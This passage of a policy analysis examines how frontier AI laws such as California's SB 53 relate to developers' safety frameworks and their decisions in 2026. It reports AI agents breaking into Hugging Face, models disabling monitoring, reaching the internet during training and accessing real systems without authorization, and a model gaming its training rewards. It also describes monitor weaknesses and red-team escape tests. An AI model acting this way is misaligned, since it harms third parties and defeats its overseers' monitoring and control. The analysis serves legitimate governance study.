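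### Decoupling or translation?

Keeping two documents isn't necessarily a sign of decoupling. California, the EU and OpenAI define the dangers differently, and a regulator shouldn't have to reconstruct a company's compliance from an internal policy written for engineers. A single document could also become so long that nobody used it. OpenAI has been open about how the two relate, and it acknowledges in its legal framework that the tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory.

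Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Two competing companies adopting the same arrangement suggests that the new legal duties encourage it, but doesn't show whether either company follows its legal document less closely than its voluntary one.

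If OpenAI's legal framework translates existing practice into legal terms, each commitment in it should correspond to something staff already do under another name. If the framework is decoupled from practice, staff should be making launch decisions without it. The published system cards support the translation reading for cyber and biological risks but give it little support for loss of control. They can't show what happened inside the company, though, and the Safety Advisory Group may have assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier in a report that OpenAI didn't publish.

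That report, if it exists, would be much better evidence than another comparison of public documents. An investigator would want to know when staff wrote it and whether anyone used it to decide on the launch, because a tier assigned after that decision would complete the paperwork without affecting the release.

A company can also follow its operating policy faithfully while neglecting its legal one. If OpenAI's engineers carefully apply the Preparedness Framework, the company may be managing most of the risks well even if nobody reads the legal framework. California would then have obtained a document with little influence on the work, but that would not make the company's safety policy as a whole symbolic.

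### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development of a model if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

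SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier, so the timing fits the idea that companies promise less once their promises become enforceable. That idea also implies that the company would have kept the pledge if breaking it had still risked only embarrassment.

Competition explains the wording of the change better than worry about liability does. The change makes a pause depend on whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. An executive who thinks that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful company would want that condition, but a lawyer worried about liability would have little reason to add it.

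Earlier events also support competition as the explanation. OpenAI added its clause on less careful competitors to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's exception appears to be, but both respond to concern about less careful competitors.

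Other developers had weakened commitments before the California law applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored developers' frameworks and found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification. The frameworks were already weak, with a median score between 16 and 21 percent on each of four aspects of risk management. The paper also noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a log of changes with its reasons. SB 53's requirement to justify material changes should help outsiders make that distinction.

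This evidence doesn't rule out a legal motive, since developers could see regulation coming before 2026 and may have revised their policies in advance. Anthropic's separate compliance document weakens the legal explanation, because the pledge was in the policy Anthropic described as voluntary. But a voluntary promise outside the official SB 53 framework can still create legal risk if the developer breaks it and a prosecutor calls it misleading.

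OpenAI's two frameworks are a better test of whether enforceability matters, because the same company used both in May 2026 and faced the same competitors. The policy it wrote for its own use requires it to halt development at the Critical level, and the one it wrote for regulators does not. Competition can't easily explain that difference. OpenAI most likely put into the legal document what it thought the law required and left out promises that went further. This is milder than deleting an existing promise, since the halt remained in the Preparedness Framework, but California gained less from making frameworks binding than it would have if the binding text had included the strictest commitments.

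The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI wrote the two documents a year apart, and the more general one may have omitted detail that OpenAI considered internal. It did omit the clause on competitors, even though that clause would have been useful to a company trying to minimize its legal obligations.

On present evidence, competition probably explains most of Anthropic's retreat, while enforceability has affected which promises OpenAI makes to the state. A more convincing test would compare promises that are hard to keep with promises that are easy to keep but whose breach a prosecutor could easily prove. If legal risk were the main cause, developers would delete the second kind too.

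### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. The suit followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days.

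OpenAI doesn't dispute that its models were responsible. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to strengthen its safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports. The complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

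The state's explanation of the attack remains an allegation. Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and failed to follow its own internal policies, a failure researchers call policy-practice decoupling.

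In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

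The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some of its released models' protections during experiments. This may be less serious than it sounds. The Preparedness Framework describes a version of this practice, because a dangerous capability may remain hidden if the model refuses to perform the test. Testing a model without some of its refusals is therefore consistent with OpenAI's published policy. It matters more whether the company contained and monitored these models as carefully as it had said.

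In May, less than two months before the attack, OpenAI listed continuous monitoring among the security measures in its legal framework and wrote that it ran models in isolated environments with restricted network access by default. If OpenAI used these measures and they failed, that is closer to means-ends decoupling. If it didn't use them, or staff ignored the alerts, its practice didn't match its policy. The attack by itself doesn't show which happened.

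### Why the case isn't an SB 53 case

Bonta's complaint alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. But its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and its opening account of the case doesn't mention SB 53. IBTimes UK also describes only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. The unfair competition claim covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support it without being a separate claim.

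The older laws offer remedies that suit the case better. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides for a fine. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. A defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

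The wording of OpenAI's legal framework may be another obstacle. The framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models deployed internally where they might circumvent oversight. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover experimental models still being tested. The state would probably answer that OpenAI defined systemic risk to include harm from developing a model, and that SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use. But the state can avoid this argument by suing over the conduct and what OpenAI told the public about it.

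Incident reporting under SB 53 may also have helped little, because most of the 80 or more cases may have fallen outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in his complaint that OpenAI had reported in October that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring. Whether that met the definition depends on facts about the agents' behavior that aren't in the report.

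If the state can use OpenAI's public safety statements in the suit to show that the company misled people, developers that keep two frameworks may face legal risk from promises in their voluntary policy, even when their official SB 53 framework omits them. This would reduce the advantage of a vague official framework, but it could also encourage developers to make fewer promises anywhere.

### Other legal action

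Before suing OpenAI, California Attorney General Bonta's office investigated the company and served it with a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times or October according to IBTimes UK. Bonta complains that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to share information. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power has had trouble finding out how a developer's practices compare with its policies, so it is less surprising that a nonprofit couldn't find out by reading system cards.

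Other state officials had already pressed OpenAI to change its practices without suing over the attack. A coalition of attorneys general called on the company to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also asked it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. Such a request, unlike a court order, doesn't oblige OpenAI to change its tests.

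Four nonprofits have brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI's business. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty, so private groups have to sue under another law. The nonprofits' central complaint is that the technology is dangerous, so a developer could lose such a case even if it had fully followed its framework.

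Neither of the Midas Project's complaints seems to have led to a public action under SB 53, although the attorney general may be investigating privately. New York's and Illinois's laws hadn't yet taken effect, and the EU had been able to fine developers only since August. No court had ruled on the state's claims against OpenAI when the suit was filed, and a ruling might not settle what it means for a developer to comply with its own framework.

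## Who decides what compliance with frontier AI law means

No court has yet interpreted SB 53, so for now developers and their lawyers largely decide what it requires. For example, OpenAI answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by citing its own clarification of its framework. The theory of legal endogeneity predicts that courts and regulators will eventually adopt interpretations like OpenAI's. How easily that could happen depends first on how much the statutes leave open to interpretation.

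### The questions SB 53 leaves to developers

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk in some detail but left developers to decide how to recognize and control it.

| Question | Who answers it | Limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model capable enough to be dangerous? | The developer sets its own thresholds | They must concern risks that fit the act's definition of catastrophe |
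| What safeguards does such a model need? | The developer | The developer must follow its framework, but no minimum applies |
| When has a model changed enough to need a new transparency report? | The developer explains in its framework how it decides | The attorney general could dispute the decision in court |
| Which industry practices should the framework adopt? | The developer describes its approach | None |
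| What may the developer redact? | The developer | It needs a listed reason, such as trade secrets or security, and must keep the original for five years |

What counts as "substantially modified" matters because developers update their models often. A developer that set a high bar for the term could release several upgrades without publishing a new risk assessment.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general make rules about the act's definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature instead. Those definitions determine which companies and models the act covers, so even the earlier draft might not have let the attorney general reject a weak threshold.

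SB 53 also dropped much of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists annual outside audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely among the missing requirements. Experts as well as developers influenced the new text. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts, and SB 53's sponsor revised the bill to match their recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

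Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* points out that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do. In Lauren Edelman's history of civil rights law, the statute came before employers' procedures. California's legislature instead made existing practices the measure of compliance. A judge who asks only whether a developer followed its own framework wouldn't be deferring in Edelman's sense, because the statute requires that test.

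### Whether another government's rules count

Developers had hoped that complying with one government's rules would satisfy others. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature didn't adopt that proposal in full, and SB 53 gives no credit for following European rules.

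California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on reporting incidents, provided the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it also breaks California law, so otherwise voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opts in. The law allows no such substitute for the duty to write and follow a framework. Illinois may be more flexible, since the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions "interoperability with certain regulatory regimes".

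### How the EU's code came about and what signing it does

The EU gave developers a formal role in writing its code of practice, but independent experts led the drafting. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage such codes and allows it to invite model providers to take part. The thirteen experts received input from more than a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticized as privileged access.

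Under Article 55, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized technical standard, but by the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. American sentencing guidelines gave companies a similar incentive to adopt compliance programs.

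Signatories set their own risk tiers and explain which risks they consider acceptable, much as in California. The difference is that they must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. An official who thinks a threshold is too high can say that the company has breached the act's separate duty to mitigate systemic risk.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If developers had fully controlled the text, there would probably have been fewer refusals. But xAI's partial signature suggests that it objected mainly to the other chapters, on transparency and copyright, so the refusals are only weak evidence that the safety chapter contained much that developers disliked.

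Companies may have more influence over the harmonized standard that could replace the code, because industry specialists do much of the work in technical standards committees. That standard would also carry more legal weight, since under the AI Act a provider who meets it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

### Law firms and auditors

Many managers will learn about these laws from a lawyer's summary. The law firm ZwillGen tells developers that a system card can satisfy the reporting duties. But its advice goes beyond compliance on paper, because the firm also tells them to comply rigorously with their frameworks and to avoid redacting so much that a document loses its value.

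The same guide describes a critical safety incident as model behavior that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The statute covers loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a developer that relied on the guide would report more than the law requires. One loosely worded sentence is weak evidence, but it illustrates how practice can become stricter than the statute when advisers overstate the law, as Krawiec expected them to.

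Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described SB 53 as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency and reporting. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026) told clients that the three state laws had created a "de facto national compliance standard". DLA Piper (2026) used similar words. Such advice encourages developers to write one framework for the whole country. But the three statutes are similar, so these lawyers are mostly describing what legislatures did. By contrast, the personnel journals that promised employers credit for grievance procedures were describing rulings that courts hadn't yet made.

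Auditors in Illinois could have more influence than law firms because developers will have to hire them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of this kind, but there is no agreed equivalent for checking whether a company has adequately tested a model for loss of control. The auditors will therefore have to borrow their methods from elsewhere.

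Developers may settle on those methods before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They and their auditors will then have almost a year to develop a routine. If other auditors copy that routine, a court could reasonably conclude that it is what "generally accepted" means.

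The Illinois law offers some protection against this. The auditor can read unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, and the audit report must include recommendations, so an auditor could propose a better test even if the developer had followed its framework perfectly. A state agency can also issue guidance. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the summary a developer publishes need only be "high-level". Developers already interpret that phrase very loosely in their postings under California's training-data law.

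The small number of developers is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs, so an audit firm that displeased one could lose about a fifth of its potential clients. Most auditors in Gujarat risked much less when they displeased a factory.

Two California bills address the shortage of trusted auditors. AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, which would make them easier to identify but wouldn't define what a good audit contains. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defense in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That would have written judicial deference to the certificates into the statute, even though their quality would have depended on the private bodies.

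### The developers' planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon offer auditors a ready-made standard. OpenAI said publicly on September 15 that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 "without government oversight". The launch date and the lack of government oversight are less certain than the talks themselves, because they come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

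The AI safety body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write norms for reporting incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes its main role as setting practical benchmarks for promises the three companies have already made publicly.

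These tasks closely match the questions that state law leaves open. If Illinois's auditors adopted SAFA's benchmarks, three regulated companies would have written much of the test for their own compliance and chosen who was qualified to apply it.

Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is also industry-funded, but the SEC supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a FINRA-style body in July, he wanted the US government to back it. As The Information described it, SAFA would have industry funding and membership like FINRA, but no public agency would supervise it.

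Setting their own standards may not have been the companies' first choice. According to 李, a White House plan for a joint public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly questioned new rules, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

Competitors still have reason to worry, because standards they had no part in discussing could later apply to their models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first evaluations. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or using rules to keep rivals out.

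In 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry association, gave a different reason for doubt. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public concern about risk, whether or not it solves the problem. Murray Edelman made much the same argument about regulatory statutes.

### What OpenAI has asked lawmakers to do

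On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois laws and stop states from applying their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. The Institute for Security and Technology analyzed the blueprint clause by clause.

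Companies' practices would thus have moved from voluntary policies into state law and then into federal law. The blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several duties depend on the term. CAISI would develop the missing tests later with the companies whose models it was measuring. It couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

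The institute's main worry is that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while the tests, definitions and trained assessors needed for a federal law would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might be subject to neither an operating state law nor a working federal one.

Other parts of the blueprint look less like capture. OpenAI would accept a mandatory government evaluation, which California doesn't require, and liability for severe harm with no blanket exemption. The institute notes that the liability principle is only one sentence long, so its effect would depend on how Congress wrote it into law.

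Developers also disagree with one another. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system, modeled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favored bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. Either OpenAI had changed its position since June or the summary obscured a real difference. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination altogether. Anyone who argues that "the industry" writes its own law therefore has to explain which company's preferences win.

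OpenAI's request in August is harder to explain as capture. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's post, which called for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. Engadget calls this a reversal of OpenAI's opposition in 2024, but California was then debating SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53.

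On a generous reading, OpenAI had learned from an expensive failure. The amendment would address SB 53's light demands on models still in testing and its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It would also expose OpenAI to penalties for a kind of failure it had just admitted to, and a company interested only in easy rules seems unlikely to volunteer for that.

On the skeptical reading, the timing matters because OpenAI was already under pressure to improve its monitoring, so a legal duty might have cost it little extra while requiring competitors to spend the same money. The proposed duty required monitoring but no particular level of safety, and its description of a serious incident resembled the accident that had already happened. OpenAI also said that state laws could form the basis of a national standard, and in June it had asked Congress to replace state law with such a standard.

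Both readings may be partly right, because a company can sincerely support a rule that also suits it. The text of a bill would help to distinguish them. The generous reading would gain support if OpenAI backed a version that let state officials inspect its monitoring logs and reject an inadequate system. If it backed only a duty to describe its monitoring in the framework, the change would add another requirement whose content developers define themselves.

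### How much of legal endogeneity has happened

Some of Lauren Edelman's stages are already visible, but the one that gives the theory its name isn't.

| Stage | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous law | Developers set the thresholds and safeguards under SB 53 | Observed |
| Professional framing | Law firms summarize the duties and describe a national standard | Observed, though some advice is stricter than the law |
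| Diffusion | OpenAI and Anthropic both keep a compliance framework separate from their voluntary policy | Early signs |
| Managerialization | Engineers could treat a reportable incident as an ordinary bug | Possible, but nobody has published fieldwork on it |
| Mobilization | OpenAI answered a complaint with its own interpretation of its framework | Begun, outside court |
| Deference | No court has ruled on a safety framework | Requires rulings that don't exist |

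California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the first relevant ruling, even though the suit relies on older laws. OpenAI has replied publicly that every major lab has identified the same challenge. In court, it could use that point to argue that it did what a reasonable developer does. A judge who accepted this argument without asking whether the usual monitoring works would be deferring much as judges deferred to grievance procedures.

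Judges don't have to accept developers' own view of what compliance requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry hadn't adopted them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives judges some reason to resist a developer's narrow reading.

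### Learning from developers or deferring to them

Legislators have good reasons to borrow from companies that know more than they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Developers have the unreleased models, the records of past failures and many of the people who can run the tests. If a state agency had designed its own test for dangerous cyber skills in 2024, the law might now require a useless test.

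This is a strong argument for consulting developers, but a weaker one for letting them decide what is adequate. An official who is learning from industry asks for evidence that a practice works, for example that a ten-day test finds dangerous abilities that a two-day test misses, while a captured official asks only whether other developers follow the practice. Both might approve the same test at first, so we can't tell them apart by whether they agree with industry at one moment.

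Their decisions should differ when a common practice fails. The Hugging Face attack gave regulators reason to ask whether developers' isolated test environments are isolated enough. A regulator that had learned from developers would now demand better isolation, even if companies used the same methods as everyone else or objected to the cost. California's officials can't require this under SB 53 unless a developer has promised it, so they would otherwise need a new statute or a court order under older law. The EU's AI Office can demand it under the existing mitigation duty, and the code of practice doesn't oblige it to accept what most developers do.

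## Whether legal duties changed development decisions in 2026

The largest developers made several unusual decisions in 2026, pausing training runs and withholding models, sometimes at considerable cost. A legal duty changed practice only if a developer would have decided differently without it, which is much harder to show than that the decisions were made.

### The main decisions and the reasons developers gave

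Several of the decisions concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives rewards for success.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason | Rule cited | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | The model was learning to game its rewards | None | Warning signs during training |
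| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month | Faults were outpacing the staff who fixed them | None | Rapid growth in the number of environments |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet new security requirements | It can't rule out "Critical" cyber capability | Preparedness Framework | New test results; the July attack on Hugging Face |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until August 28 | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | Preparedness Framework, in part | The same two events |
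| Disclosed August 31 | Anthropic pauses outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Time to add monitoring and stronger isolation | None | Incidents disclosed on July 30 and August 4 |
| Disclosed September 15 | Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | None reported | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An assumption in its safety case had failed | Its safety case | A model in training gained internet access |
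| Reported September 28 | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't stay reliably within its authorized scope | None reported | Internal tests; the September pause |

OpenAI explained its August decisions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic explained its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Neither company named a law as a reason, and news reports of the later decisions don't mention one either. Meta's delay adds little to the comparison because ETV Bharat's report gives only Mark Zuckerberg's general explanation.

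A company's silence about the law is weak evidence that the law didn't affect its decisions. Its lawyers might object to any public statement that continuing development would have been illegal, since that would concede that the law covered the work. But OpenAI did discuss the law publicly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed SB 53 among the laws the company had supported. He also wrote there that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework", presenting the obligation as coming from OpenAI's own policy.

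### What the new safety processes require

Before the July attack, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. The company had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it wasn't monitoring that model, according to the chief scientist's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

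OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas Frimpong feared that new committees would leave staff needing several approvals to stop a system.

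OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, not to the company's total computing cost. A company interested only in paperwork would avoid this continuing expense.

In September, OpenAI also acted on a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough if certain assumptions hold. It assumed that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When a model did gain access, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. If the company's account is right, staff used the safety case to make a decision rather than just filing it.

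During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company repaired. It resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also changed its pre-release tests. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack to check whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of simulated runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Later that month, the company decided that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).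 OpenAI sets that bar itself, but testing had some effect on its decisions, since it led the company to cancel the release.

Anthropic had a real procedure for checking its training environments, but it did not always work. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for training and reinstated them only after repairs. Its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

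Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's new controls. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

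### Incidents and publicity

Security incidents explain the timing of most of the summer decisions. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and before concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Anthropic paused its outside evaluations after learning that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during such tests. Both companies then strengthened the isolation and monitoring that had failed.

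OpenAI mildly disputed this explanation. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), though it said the incident had made the work more urgent. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training after the incident to harden its systems. The second account fits the sequence of events better.

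Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Supporters of incident reporting hope companies will learn from each other in this way. But the attack may well have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so this is better evidence that disclosure is useful than that SB 53 had an effect.

It is harder to tell whether developers respond to the danger itself or to the bad publicity. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run before it told the public about the incident. Anthropic discarded its February training and froze its environments in April without public pressure over either problem, and described both decisions at the end of August. These cases suggest that developers sometimes act on a problem before it becomes a scandal, although managers may also act because they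 expect a leak.

The February and April decisions also show that the summer's incidents weren't the only cause. In early April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Gizmodo, this was around the time the company announced that it wouldn't release Mythos to the public because of the model's cyber capabilities. All of this happened after SB 53 took effect, so the timing doesn't rule out that the law had an influence. However, Anthropic gave technical reasons that would have applied without the law.

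### The developers' own frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains the Astra decision better than it explains the others. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical cyber capability, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it couldn't rule out that level of capability in Astra, and announced the pause the next day. The framework's rule helps explain why OpenAI imposed its strictest requirements on Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

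But someone still had to decide that the policy applied. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reported on July 25 that several experts thought the models behind the attack met the Critical definition. The Midas Project's founder agreed that they met it on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the definition's reference to flaws "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but thirteen days later it applied the same text to a different model.

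The incident may have made stopping seem necessary, and so made OpenAI more willing to use a rule it already had. The rule would then have determined which work stopped. Without internal documents, it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it still paused some training that summer. It therefore didn't need a written pledge to pause, though it stopped only particular environments and tests, not the development of a whole model. A pledge may matter more when the pause would be longer or more expensive.

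OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new text will show whether the company still wants a rule requiring it to halt, now that it has seen the effects of following one.

### Commercial reasons

OpenAI said the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But safety often serves a developer's commercial interests too. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a model that games its rewards in training may also be worse at its intended tasks.

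Commercial considerations could explain much of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a new flagship to sell. Canceling an improved version probably cost it less than holding back the original would have. The August pause is harder to explain this way because it affected the flagship before customers had it.

Competition may explain the length of the pauses better than it explains why they began. OpenAI kept working on customer products during the August pause and released Astra within four weeks of its warning about the model. The September pause was shorter still. OpenAI says it resumed work once its safeguards were ready, and it had a strong commercial reason to finish them quickly.

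### How SB 53 could have acted indirectly

SB 53 doesn't specify when developers must pause, and its fines are small compared with the cost of responding to these incidents. Experts told Forlini that the computing alone for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at least four times the maximum fine for one violation. If the law influenced OpenAI, it was probably by changing what the company's promises meant or what its executives learned.

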